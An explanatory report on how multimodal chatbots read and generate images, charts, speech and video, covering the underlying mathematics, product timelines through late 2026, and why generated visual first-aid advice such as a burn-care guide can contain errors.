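# Chatbots that answer with pictures, speech and infographics, and the safety of generated visual advice

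## What does it mean for a chatbot to answer with pictures and sound?

A multimodal model is an AI model that handles more than one kind of data, such as text together with images, audio or video. The best-known chatbots now run on such models. ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Grok (xAI) and Claude (Anthropic) all accept photographs as well as typed questions, and most can reply with a generated picture. Several can hold a spoken conversation. People ask for portraits and jokes, but also for diagrams, maps, charts and instructions.

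A chatbot asked in 2022 for a one-page picture guide to treating a burn could offer only a written list. As of December 2026, most of the big assistants will return a finished page showing a hand under a running tap, how many minutes to keep it there, a dressing, and perhaps a column of things to avoid. The page looks like a leaflet from a clinic's waiting room, but no clinician has read it. The person who asked for it probably doesn't know how to treat a burn, so they would struggle to spot a mistake.

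### Taking in and giving out

The same person could instead photograph the burn and ask whether it needs a doctor. The model would then answer an image with text, whereas the picture guide requires it to turn text into an image. These abilities are separate and reached the public at different times, and some assistants can interpret images but not generate them. They also fail differently. If the model misreads the photograph, it gives bad advice about that person's hand. When it draws the guide, it may print "2 minutes" under the tap where the usual first-aid advice is about twenty, even if it would have given the right number in a written answer.

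Sound can also be input or output. Someone with one hand under the tap might ask a question aloud and listen to the reply, using speech for both. Someone who dictates a question and reads the answer uses speech only as input.

A chatbot can produce a picture in three ways. It can send a prompt to a separate image model, make the image itself (native image generation), or write code that draws a chart or diagram (a code-drawn visual). In a code-drawn visual, the code computes every position and size. The method affects which mistakes are likely.

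### Infographics and visual advice

An infographic, such as the burn guide, is a picture that combines data graphics, text and illustration to convey information. Visual advice is a wider term for any generated picture that shows the viewer what is true or what to do, such as a dosage chart, a map, an anatomical drawing or a set of steps. An anatomical drawing with no text is visual advice but not really an infographic.

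Whether a picture counts as visual advice depends on its purpose in the conversation. *Large Language Models can Share Images, Too!* (2023) lists six reasons for sharing an image in a chat: spreading information, social bonding, humour, visual clarification, changing the topic, and expressing emotion or opinion. Visual advice covers the first and the fourth. A joke picture of a man frying an egg on his forearm doesn't need to be accurate about burns. The boundary is blurry, since one user might only daydream over a floor plan that another would build from, and the file doesn't show which use is intended.

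### From fetching pictures to drawing them

Chatbots could share pictures before they could generate them. *Building Multimodal AI Chatbots* (2023) describes a design in which a classifier predicted whether a picture would suit the conversation at that point, and a retriever fetched the best match from a database. If a user asked such a system for a burn guide, it could at most find an existing leaflet. In a later design, the chatbot wrote a description of a suitable image and a second model generated a new picture from it.

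OpenAI brought image input and output to a mass audience in the autumn of 2023. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 with vision, let ChatGPT users upload photographs and ask about them. Weeks later ChatGPT gained DALL·E 3, a separate model that generated images from prompts the chatbot wrote. Its illustrations were attractive, but image generators had long been poor at producing legible text, and a guide to treating burns is of little use if its captions are garbled.

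That changed on March 25, 2025, when OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), a supplement to its published account of the model's risks and safeguards, that the new generator could reliably put text into images and draw on everything the model knew. The pictures were meant to be "not only beautiful, but also useful." This is probably the most important date in the sequence for visual advice, because most of a guide's instructions are in its captions and labels. Developers of other software got the same technology in April 2025, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*.

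Google followed in August 2025 with an image model nicknamed Nano Banana, which could blend several reference photographs into one picture and keep a face consistent across images. Nano Banana Pro came later that year and Nano Banana 2 early in 2026. OpenAI replaced its image model in December 2025 and promised more precise edits and up to four times the speed (*The new ChatGPT Images is here*, 2025).

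ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, was OpenAI's first image model with built-in reasoning, meaning that it could search the web and check its own output before delivering a picture, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text*. The company also claimed denser text, better placement of objects, and large gains in Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Hindi and Bengali. But OpenAI acknowledged that the model could struggle with pictures that depend on a precise model of the physical world. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* includes origami guides among the examples. Like a guide to dressing a burn, these show, step by step, hands doing something to an object.

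OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 on September 8, 2026. It promised closer likenesses to people in reference photographs, more accurate content in images that include real-world information, and a tool called Sketch for drawing a rough layout by hand (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026). OpenAI gave no figure for the improvement in accuracy. Version 2.6, released on November 4, added short looping animations (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026).

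### What the assistants offer in December 2026

ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all generate photographs and illustrations. Claude does not, but it offers diagrams and code-based graphics, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026), which compared the four in early November. A burn guide from Claude would therefore be drawn with code, using boxes, arrows, simple shapes and typed captions. Code prints the captions exactly as the model wrote them, which removes one source of error, but the instructions in them can still be wrong.

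The same comparison put ChatGPT ahead on image quality, citing rankings in which people vote between pictures without knowing which model made them. On one such leaderboard in September, OpenAI's April model scored 1,339, while Nano Banana 2 was fifth with 1,254. These votes are weak evidence that a burn guide is accurate, since a voter can prefer the clearer layout without checking whether the number of minutes is right.

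The answer a user gets can also depend on whether they pay. When Images 2.0 launched, everyone could use the quick mode, but eWeek reported that OpenAI kept the "thinking" mode, which adds web search and reasoning, for paying subscribers. This was still true in November, according to Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Images 2.6 Explained* (2026), a small technology site's guide that quotes OpenAI's help pages. The Plus, Pro and Business plans include images with thinking, and the free plan does not. If a subscriber and a free user type the same request about a burn, the subscriber's page may be prepared with web search and reasoning and the free user's without them.

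A user who notices a wrong number on a page can select that area and ask for a change, but OpenAI warns that "edits may extend beyond the area you selected," as quoted by Digital Matters. Details often degraded during targeted edits in version 2.0, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Images gets faster, with sharper details and more refined edits* (2026), and OpenAI presented version 2.5 as an improvement. Rereading the whole guide after fixing one line would still be sensible.

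Some chatbots send pictures that the user did not request. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a social chat system in which the language model can call a separate image generator when it predicts that a picture would enrich the conversation. The stated aim is engagement. Such a system could illustrate a chat about a kitchen accident even if the user only wanted to complain about it.

### How much people use them, and for what

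*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google staff, reports that within a week of Nano Banana's launch, 10 million people had started using the Gemini app and users had made more than 200 million images. By May 2026 the total number of images had passed 50 billion, an average of roughly 1.3 billion a week.

OpenAI reported more than 3 billion generated images a week in September 2026 and 4 billion in November. The November figure covers ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex, and the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. ChatGPT users account for 1.5 billion a week, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product. If the two figures count images the same way, more than half of the images come from outside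 ChatGPT, and some people who see them may not know that an OpenAI model was involved.

Fry also put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, up from the 1 billion reported in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) at the end of July. About 250 million people a week use its voice features. That number includes dictation, so it doesn't show how many people listen to spoken answers.

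Nobody has published a figure for how many of the pictures are visual advice, but the Google study comes closest. Tucker-Ray and colleagues used software to group 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 into clusters by topic. A mathematical privacy guarantee kept the researchers from reading any prompt or seeing any image. One of their five categories is educational and technical media, which they define partly as "simplifying complex data or processes into clear visual formats." Its clusters include medical and scientific illustration, organic chemistry structures, personalised exercise and posture correction, and guides to repairing physical items. The burn guide would fit in this category.

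That category supplied 64 of the 831 clusters, about 8 percent. Its share of images may differ, because clusters vary in size and the researchers kept only those recreational clusters that matched known social media trends. But even a small share can matter. If one OpenAI image in a hundred were visual advice, that would be 40 million pictures a week.

In the study, most of the users who asked for step-by-step aids and scientific illustrations, and whose role the software could identify, were students or individual researchers. Teachers and makers of teaching material were more common among those asking for diagrams and infographics. In many conversations, the software could not identify the user's role. The pattern is a little worrying because learners are the people least likely to catch an error, but it rests on automatic classification that no human could check against the conversations.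 The study also used only the requests, so its data cannot show whether any of the pictures were right.

### Three ways a picture can do harm

A chatbot can give a wrong answer to an honest request. For example, a user asks how to treat a burn, and the page shows an ice pack held against the skin, or tells the user to dress the burn before cooling it. Nobody meant any harm, and nothing in the picture is shocking. The answer needs to be accurate or, failing that, the user needs a way to notice the error before acting on it.

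A model can also fulfil a request that itself calls for false or dangerous content. A user who asks for a hospital-style poster recommending butter on burns may believe the remedy works or may want to fool other people, but the poster is the same either way. Better drawing makes the problem worse, because a sharper poster with cleaner lettering is more convincing. The model has to refuse the request or correct the advice, which is difficult because a teacher might want the same poster as an example of bad advice.

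Both cases can involve functional visual harm, which is harm from what a generated picture enables people to do or believe, whether or not it shows anything shocking. A filter that looks for blood or nudity would not flag the butter poster. This report later covers test results on how developers' checks handle such pictures.

Chatbots can also generate pictures of real people who never agreed to appear in them. Such an image can wrong the person depicted even if it gives no advice, and sexual images are the gravest example. The tools make likenesses easy to produce. Nearly 80 percent of conversations in the social and viral clusters that Tucker-Ray and colleagues examined involved people, and one cluster consisted of requests for scenes of crying with celebrities in convenience stores at night. ChatGPT's November update lets users save a reference photograph and call it up by name in later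 chats, which led Digital Matters to advise organisations to set a consent rule before anyone stores a picture of a colleague.

One image can both mislead a patient and wrong the person it shows. If a poster recommending butter for burns used a real burns surgeon's face without her approval, correcting the advice would still leave her face on the poster.

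## How does a language model read and draw images?

A language model computes with long lists of numbers called vectors. When the person with the burn types "does this need a doctor?", software splits the question into tokens, the units in which a model processes data, and looks up a vector for each one. The model works on this sequence of vectors rather than on the letters. A photograph can't be looked up this way, so a multimodal model needs another way to turn it into vectors of the same length.

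### From photograph to vectors

In the usual method, software first cuts a photograph into a grid of small square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side. With 16-pixel patches, a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels yields 64 patches along each side, or 4,096 in all. Each patch holds 256 pixels, and each pixel has a value for red, green and blue, so a patch starts out as a list of 768 numbers.

A neural network called the encoder takes in all those lists, along with each patch's position in the grid. It relates the patches to one another, so its vector for a patch of red skin also contains information about the knuckle beside it. A small connecting layer converts the encoder's vectors to the length that the language model uses, and in some systems it also merges neighbouring patches to keep the sequence short. The software then inserts the image vectors into the same sequence as the words,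 at the point where the user attached the photograph. The sequence now contains up to a few thousand vectors from the picture and perhaps ten from the question, and the model can use any of them to produce each word of its answer.

A model can only use the information about a picture that its encoder preserves. Developers commonly train encoders such as Google's SigLIP by matching pictures with their captions, which favours the general meaning of a picture over its exact geometry. Two photographs of a blistered thumb should get similar vectors even if the thumb is in a different corner of each. Drawing, however, needs precise positions and textures. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of image generators, describes how Janus-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, works around this conflict by using SigLIP to interpret pictures and a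 separate encoder to generate them. The conflict may also help explain why a chatbot can describe a chart fluently but be vague about whether a bar reaches 47 or 52.

### Sending a prompt to a separate image model

The simplest way for a chatbot to produce a picture is to have another program make it. ChatGPT did this by sending requests, known as tool calls, to DALL·E 3. OpenAI describes the DALL·E series as diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in steps. The company also notes that some user prompts never led to a tool call, so no picture appeared.

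In the basic version of this arrangement, the chat model sends the image model only a written description. Suppose the chat model could have stated that a burn needs twenty minutes under the tap but left the number out of the description. The image model has no access to the conversation, so it would have to fill the space with something. Separate image models also tended to misspell words. Ball explains in *AI Image Generation*, a developer's guide based on his own experiments, that most image models received their prompts in chunks of words. A model that gets "chocolate" as one or two chunks has no list of letters to copy. Research from 2022 fixed much of the problem by giving the model access to individual characters.

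Newer systems still rewrite prompts. Alibaba's Wan-Image uses a small language model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to expand short requests, and one with 30 billion for complicated ones. Wu and colleagues observe that the quality of pictures from short prompts often depends more on this rewriter than on the image model. If a user types only "burn guide, one page", most of the facts on the page may come from the rewriter, before any drawing starts.

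### The mathematics of native generation

Native generation has no such handover, so the whole conversation, including the photograph of the burn, can shape the picture. Most designs combine next-token prediction with some form of diffusion.

Next-token prediction is how language models produce text. The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. For three tokens:

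p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a model assigns 0.5 to "cool" as the first word of its answer, 0.8 to "the" after "cool", and 0.6 to "burn" after "cool the". The phrase "cool the burn" then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of each token that actually comes next in real text. This lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the product of those probabilities. Models that generate each item in a sequence based on the ones before it are called autoregressive.

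A picture can go through the same procedure once it is split into tokens. Using every pixel as a token would make the sequence far too long, since a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 1,048,576 of them. Generators therefore work on a compressed version. If the compressor reduces each side sixteenfold, the picture becomes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096, positions. This reduces computation even more than it shortens the sequence, because a transformer, the type of network behind most of these models, relates positions in pairs. The 4,096 positions make about 17 million pairs, compared with more than a trillion for the pixels.

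Compression loses detail because each position now stands for a square of 256 pixels, which a decoder has to reconstruct from a short list of numbers. Wan-Image compresses by this factor and keeps 48 numbers per position, or 196,608 for the whole picture, compared with more than 3 million colour values in the original. A digit in a small caption might be only 12 pixels high, so the "2" in "20 minutes" could fit inside a single position. How crisp it looks depends partly on the decoder. Qwen-Image, another Alibaba model, uses a decoder with extra training on pictures full of text.

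Diffusion fills the grid differently. In training, software takes the compressed version of a real picture and mixes in random noise, written ε. The amount depends on a setting t. The network receives the noisy version xₜ and predicts the noise, and the loss is the average squared difference between the true noise and the prediction:

L_image = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

A network that can predict the noise in a picture can also remove it. To make a new picture, the system starts with pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the prompt. It works on every part of the picture at once, whereas next-token prediction usually produces the parts one after another. Early diffusion models needed hundreds or thousands of steps to make a good picture.

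Transfusion, a design that researchers at Meta and elsewhere published in 2024, trained one transformer to do both. Words enter as ordinary tokens, and pictures enter as patches of continuous numbers. Each word can draw only on what came before it, while the patches of a picture can draw on one another in every direction. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

L = L_text + λ × L_image

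The developers choose the weight λ. A larger value makes mistakes in pictures count more relative to mistakes in text. Because both losses adjust the same network, what it learns from written first-aid advice can influence what it draws, but the formula does not require the drawing to agree with the text.

Most recent systems have replaced noise prediction with flow matching, which learns a direct route from noise to picture. For example, if one number in the compressed grid is −0.4 in the noise and 0.8 in the real picture, the network learns to predict the difference, 1.2, from points along the way, such as −0.1 a quarter of the way there. Straighter routes take fewer steps. Wu and colleagues compared ten technical reports from April 2025 to April 2026 and found near-consensus on flow matching.

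### Two open models, two designs

Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 (2025) uses the Transfusion design at industrial scale. It combines an autoregressive transformer, like a chatbot's, with a flow-matching component that produces the image. The model has 80 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each token, because it picks eight of its 64 specialised sub-networks, or experts, each time. Its developers started from more than 10 billion images and discarded over half. When a user supplies a picture to edit, the model places that picture's tokens before the new picture's tokens, as earlier sentences precede later ones in a conversation.

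LongCat-Next (2026), from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, predicts picture tokens the way a language model predicts words, rather than using diffusion. It handles sound as tokens too. Its compressor shrinks each side of a picture 28-fold, so each position covers a square of 784 pixels. It describes each position with eight entries from codebooks, which are fixed lists of 16,384 patterns each. The eight entries hold 112 bits of information, compared with 18,816 bits for the square's raw colours. The developers use several codebooks per position to recover detail that a single one would lose.

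Neither approach has become standard. According to Wu and colleagues, Qwen-Image and ByteDance's Seedream are still essentially diffusion models, with language models attached to interpret the request. Wan-Image has an autoregressive planner and a separate renderer. The term "native" therefore covers a range of designs and doesn't indicate how closely a product's language and drawing parts are connected.

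### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has published very little about the design of its image generator. In March 2025 it stated that GPT-4o's image generator was, unlike DALL·E, "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT." OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) contains another clue in a sample picture. The picture looks like a phone photograph of a woman writing on a glass whiteboard, and OpenAI included the prompt that specifies what she writes.

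The text on the board proposes modelling text, pixels and sound with "one big autoregressive transformer." One of the two drawbacks it lists is that different kinds of data carry information at different rates. The fixes are to model compressed representations and add "a powerful decoder." A small diagram in the bottom corner shows "tokens -> [transformer] -> [diffusion] -> pixels".

Taken literally, the diagram shows a transformer that produces a compressed version of the picture and a diffusion model that turns that version into pixels. This would fit OpenAI's statement, since the part embedded in ChatGPT would still be autoregressive. But the whiteboard is a demonstration of legible handwriting, with no statement that GPT-4o works this way.

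Outside researchers tried to work out how GPT-4o generates images. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), a study that tested its image generation, sketched several possible decoders and labelled them as speculation. heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* reports that Yan and colleagues argued for a "diffusion head". They cited the whiteboard, and they considered the images' quality, varied textures and convincing natural scenes typical of diffusion. The evidence from appearance is fairly weak, because a good enough decoder of another kind might produce similar images.

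OpenAI was no more forthcoming about later versions. When it launched ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, it called the model "GPT for images" and declined to say whether it used diffusion, autoregression or a hybrid, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. Neither OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published that September, describes the architecture. Outsiders still don't know how far the system compresses a picture, what its decoder is, how large it is, or how much of it the chat model and the image generator share. Wu and colleagues find Google almost as secretive about Nano Banana. The open models' mechanisms are therefore the best available guide, though an approximate one, to the products most people use.

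### Why a bar for 47 can end up at 52

Suppose a user asks for a bar chart in which one bar represents 47 percent. The vertical axis runs from 0 to 60 over 720 pixels, so each percentage point takes 12 pixels and the bar should be 564 pixels tall. The generator draws it 624 pixels tall, the correct height for 52 percent, but labels it "47%".

What training rewards is a more important cause of the error than coarse compression. The 60-pixel error spans nearly four positions in a sixteenfold grid, so the grid is fine enough to show the difference.

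The diffusion loss compares the added noise with the network's prediction of it across the whole picture. If the bar is 80 pixels wide, the strip between 47 and 52 covers 4,800 pixels, less than half a percent of the image. A mistake there adds little to the total, and the loss has no separate term for whether a height matches its label. Training also does little to teach the network the link between the number and the height. In most training examples the noise hides only part of the real chart, so the network can infer the top of the bar from what remains visible, without using the "47" in the caption. Many captions don't list the values. When the system makes a new chart, it starts from pure noise and has only the caption to work from.

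Autoregressive drawing has a similar problem. A model that draws row by row from the top has to choose where the bar begins before it has drawn the baseline. If it starts the bar too high, it will most likely continue the bar down to the baseline, and the chart will look coherent even though the bar is too tall.

Training teaches an image generator something about proportion. Charts rarely show a bar for 47 shorter than a bar for 30, so the generator will usually get the order of the bars right. But it learns this as a tendency and never has to multiply 47 by 12. Wu and colleagues make the same point about a simpler request, a red cube to the left of a blue sphere. A basic generator can return an attractive picture with the two reversed, because its training favours what looks likely over what the prompt specified. Ball explains the six-fingered hands in early AI pictures in a similar way,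 saying that the models had learned what hands look like as a texture but not how many fingers they have.

Better models and training data can make such errors rarer. Developers can also add a later round of training that rewards accurate charts, if they have a reliable way to score them. Even then, the system would still sample from a range of likely pictures, so a second request could put the bar at 46 or 49. In March 2025, OpenAI showed how much attempts can vary by labelling its own examples with the number of tries. The whiteboard was the best of 8 attempts and a labelled diagram of a vehicle with triangular wheels was the best of about 16, whereas a ChatGPT user who asks once gets only one attempt.

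### How code sets the height

To make a code-drawn visual, the language model writes a short program, which other software runs. The program might contain the list 30, 47, 52 and an instruction to a plotting library to draw bars. The library works out the scale, here 12 pixels per unit, and draws the second bar 564 pixels tall every time. If the user changes 47 to 48 and the scale stays the same, the bar grows by exactly 12 pixels and nothing else moves.

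The launch page for GPT-4o's image generator illustrates the contrast. OpenAI gave the model a program for a three-dimensional banner, with a logo five units left of centre and the words "I am 4-o" five units right. It then asked for "an image of what this means to you". A browser running the program would compute both positions, but an image generator draws a likely scene from the program's text, treating the distances as part of the prompt rather than computing positions from them.

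Code guarantees only that the picture matches the program. The model can still type 52 where the source has 47, copy the wrong column of a table, or choose a misleading scale. If the axis starts at 40, the bar for 52 is 71 percent taller than the bar for 47, although the value is only 11 percent higher.

Code that draws a chart doesn't always calculate the chart's dimensions. Chatbots often draw diagrams in SVG, a text format for shapes, and a model writing SVG directly may set a rectangle's height to 624 pixels without running a calculation. The browser will draw the rectangle at that height, but the number came from next-token prediction and may be wrong. A chart is safer when the program contains the data and a formula for the scale. Anyone who can read the code can then check where a height came from, which is impossible with a generated picture.

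Code draws people and objects badly. A program can place "20 minutes" precisely under a tap, but it will probably draw the hand crudely. Ball recommends using a generator for the creative part and ordinary code for sizing, layout and anything else that must be exact. For a burn guide, the generator would draw the hand and the dressing, and code would add the captions and arrows on top, though the drawings could still show the wrong action.

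### Searching, planning and checking

Some products now do a lot of work before and after drawing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates*, ChatGPT's thinking mode and Google's Nano Banana Pro can both reason before they draw, and the time ChatGPT spends reasoning depends on the mode the user selects. heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web* describes a stage in which the model structures the visual task. ChatGPT can then produce a series of up to eight pictures with the same characters and objects.

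To make the burn guide, the model might search for current first-aid advice, find the recommended cooling time, and write a plan with a title, four panels and the exact words for each. The image generator then draws the page. The finished picture goes through an encoder, as an uploaded photograph would, and the model compares it with the plan. If the caption under the tap has wrongly come out as "2 minutes", the system can redraw the page before the user sees it.

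That sequence is partly inferred, because OpenAI has not said how many times the system checks a picture or what triggers a new attempt. Wu and colleagues conjecture that closed products contain a loop of four parts: a planner, a renderer, a verifier and a refiner that can use tools. They infer this from behaviour such as unannounced corrections of broken pictures and the redrawing of a single region, and they call their diagram of the loop tentative.

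Several open research systems use such loops. GEMS (2026) plans, checks and refines in an order its developers fixed in advance, and Gen-Searcher (2026) adds web search. JarvisArt (2025) is less constrained and chooses among over 200 photo-editing tools as it works. In a simpler approach, the model writes out its reasoning and then draws the image in one sequence, and nothing checks the result afterwards.

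Search and planning mainly help with facts that the model would otherwise have to recall. Images 2.0 has a knowledge cutoff of December 2025, so it can't accurately show anything newer without a search. But a search can return a page with bad advice, which the plan will then include. If the verifier only compares the picture with the plan, it will approve a well-lettered picture that repeats the bad advice.

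Checking also depends on how well the model interprets pictures. A misspelled heading is fairly easy to detect. The bar drawn at 52 is harder, because its label correctly reads "47%" and a verifier that relies on labels will miss the error. To catch it, the verifier would have to measure the bar against the axis, either with a precise encoder or by running code on the pixels. Experiments are needed to show whether such checks reduce errors in practice.

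A model can also reason inside the picture it generates. To test Images 2.5 on biological and cybersecurity questions, OpenAI told the model to generate an image containing a scratchpad and a final answer, then graded only the answer. Writing out "47 × 12 = 564" before drawing a bar might similarly help the model make a chart, though it would still have to draw the bar at the right height.

### How errors carry over between edits

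When a user asks the chatbot to fix a mistake in a chart drawn by code, the model changes a line of the program and the software redraws the rest from the same instructions. To fix a generated picture, the system typically produces a new picture from the old one, and any part of it may change.

Wu and colleagues describe the input to each round as a growing sequence of the original picture, the first instruction, the second picture, the second instruction, and so on. An error in an early picture therefore becomes part of the input for later ones. If the bar stands at 52 and the user asks only for a different colour, the model has a picture showing 52 and perhaps a sentence from several turns back giving the value as 47. A good editor should usually copy the existing picture, so a system that is better at preserving what it has drawn will also keep the error more faithfully.

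Each time the system compresses a picture and reconstructs it, the picture loses a little detail, and the loss becomes visible after several rounds. Small text is especially vulnerable, and a small risk to each label can add up on a crowded page. As an invented example, suppose a page has 20 labels and each has a 99 percent chance of surviving an edit unchanged. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 20 survive five edits is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent.

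Developers limit the drift in several ways. Some models receive the old picture in two forms, one that captures its meaning and one that preserves fine detail. Others mark the old picture as clean and the new one as noisy, so the network can tell them apart. In tests by Wu and colleagues, open models drifted markedly after three or more rounds, while Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, the model behind Images 2.0, drifted less. For version 2.5, OpenAI promised that edits would build on one another "without degrading image quality over time", and version 2.6 offered more control over editing rounds. Even when image quality holds, though, an edit can make a picture less accurate, for example by moving a line on a chart.

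The day OpenAI released Images 2.5, the programmer Simon Willison gave it a published line chart of spending on AI agents and asked for a picture of a raccoon scientist studying the chart. The result had the title, the axes, a blue line climbing to about $600 a day, and a raccoon in a lab coat. Willison was trying out the tool and didn't compare the new line with the original. A reader who saw the picture elsewhere would have only the raccoon as a reason to suspect that an image generator had handled the data.

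## How do speech and video output work, and what risks do they add?

A person holding a burnt hand under the tap may find it easier to talk than to type. Early voice assistants used three separate programs to answer a spoken question. A speech recogniser turned the recording into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a text-to-speech program read it aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

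The language model in such a chain receives only the words, so "I've burnt my hand" reaches it as the same text whether the speaker is gasping in pain or calm. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) describes two further faults. Each program adds a delay, so the user typically waits several seconds for a reply, whereas people in conversation reply after about 230 milliseconds on average. The chain is also designed for speakers who take turns without overlapping, although 10 to 20 percent of speaking time in real conversations overlaps.

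Models that process sound directly preserve tone of voice and avoid most of the delay. GPT-4o replied to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode also handled sound in a single model, but it relied on silence to tell when the user had finished speaking, so it could interrupt someone who had paused to think. Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai, was full-duplex, meaning it could listen and speak at the same time.

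### How a codec turns a voice into tokens

A language model can only continue a recording if the sound comes as tokens. Moshi gets them from a neural audio codec called Mimi, a network that compresses sound and reconstructs it. Mimi takes in 24,000 measurements of the sound wave per second and divides them into frames of 80 milliseconds, or 12.5 frames a second. It describes each frame with one entry from each of eight codebooks, the same kind of fixed list that LongCat-Next uses for pictures. Each codebook has 2,048 entries, and because 2,048 is 2 to the power of 11, it takes 11 bits to specify one of them:

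8 entries × 11 bits × 12.5 frames = 1,100 bits per second

An uncompressed recording with 16 bits per measurement would need 384,000 bits per second, about 350 times as many.

Seven of Mimi's codebooks work by successive correction. The first supplies the closest pattern it has to the original sound, the second supplies the closest pattern to what the first missed, and so on. Suppose a codec had to store 0.737. A list of tenths would give 0.7, leaving 0.037, and a list of hundredths would add 0.04, for a total of 0.74. Further lists would bring the total closer. The remaining codebook captures mostly linguistic content, roughly which speech sounds the person is making. Défossez and colleagues kept it separate because sound quality suffered when one series carried both the words and the acoustic detail.

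The eight codebooks produce 100 audio tokens per second of speech, while the same second of English takes three or four text tokens. Five minutes of speech would therefore take 30,000 audio tokens. Moshi uses two transformers to avoid processing these as one long sequence. A large one takes one step per frame, or 3,750 steps for the five minutes, and a small one fills in the eight tokens within each frame.

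Moshi, a speech-to-speech model, also predicts text tokens for the words it is about to speak, just ahead of the matching sound. Défossez and colleagues found that this greatly improved the factual and linguistic quality of its speech.

### Speech models since Moshi

Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni relies on text even more. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a large network, the Thinker, that writes the reply and a smaller one, the Talker, that turns it into audio tokens. The Talker also has access to the sounds and pictures in the conversation, which helps it adapt its loudness and emotional tone. A safety filter can change the Thinker's text before the Talker speaks it.

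Alibaba did not release the encoder that made the Talker's training data. Chen (2026), in *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker*, worked out from the model's behaviour that the encoder acts like Mimi with 16 codebooks instead of Moshi's eight. Having twice as many codebooks doubles the bit rate to 2,200 bits per second, which leaves more room for the details of a voice.

Qwen3-Omni's theoretical delay before its first sound is 234 milliseconds. Preparing the input takes 72 milliseconds, the Thinker's first token 88, the Talker's first token 57, and the rest of the frame and its conversion to sound 17. With six requests running at once, the delay grows to 1,172 milliseconds. With a single user, the model then computes each 80-millisecond frame in about 38 milliseconds, so it generates speech faster than the listener hears it.

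OpenAI moved ChatGPT Voice to a full-duplex model, GPT-Live, on July 8, 2026. Uberti and Malkani, two OpenAI engineers, explain that earlier systems relied on a small "turn detector" to predict when the user had finished speaking. GPT-Live has no turn detector in its audio path. It chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It passes harder questions to a stronger model, which at launch was GPT-5.5, and can keep talking while it waits for the result. Neither the launch announcement nor OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes the codec.

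Paying subscribers got GPT-Live-1 as their default, and free users got a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini. Other companies could build on the larger model from September 10, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). They could already use GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model released in May. It has five levels of reasoning effort and is set to "low" by default, according to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026). Someone who calls a company's automated health line therefore can't tell how much reasoning goes into the answer, although OpenAI requires developers to make clear that the caller is talking to an AI.

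### Video with sound

Video generators commonly extend the diffusion method used for still pictures. They represent the clip as a block compressed in time as well as in width and height, and remove noise from the whole block. For example, an eight-second clip of 1,280 by 720 pixels at 24 frames a second, compressed sixteenfold each in width and height and fourfold in time, becomes a block of 80 × 45 × 48 = 172,800 positions. That is about 42 times as many as for the square picture in the previous section, which is one reason generated clips are usually short and a chatbot normally delivers one as a finished file.

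A video's sound can come from a second model that adds a soundtrack to the finished pictures, or one system can generate sound and pictures together. In that case each influences the other, so speech is more likely to match the lips. Google's Veo 3 brought clips with dialogue and sound effects to the Gemini app in May 2025, and OpenAI's Sora 2 followed in a separate app that September.

A first-aid clip can get the timing wrong as well as the facts. An eight-second clip can't show a burn being cooled for twenty minutes, so a caption or the voice-over has to give the duration. A viewer who only copies the action would rinse the burn too briefly.

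Receiving live video from a user is a different function from generating video. GPT-Live launched without support for video or screen sharing, so users who wanted to point a camera at a burn while talking had to switch to an older voice mode.

### Listening to advice

*Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested voice systems with spoken questions that averaged about 173 words a minute. At that pace, a 300-word answer on burns would last 104 seconds. A reader could quickly find how long to cool the burn, but a listener has to wait for that detail and then remember it. A written answer can also link each claim to a source. A spoken answer could name its sources, but the listener can't click on them, and hearing web addresses read out would be tedious.

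ChatGPT Voice can show information cards during a conversation, and OpenAI gives weather, stocks and sports as examples. Cards and transcripts help if the person looks at the screen, but someone using voice because their hands are busy may leave the phone on the counter and never see them.

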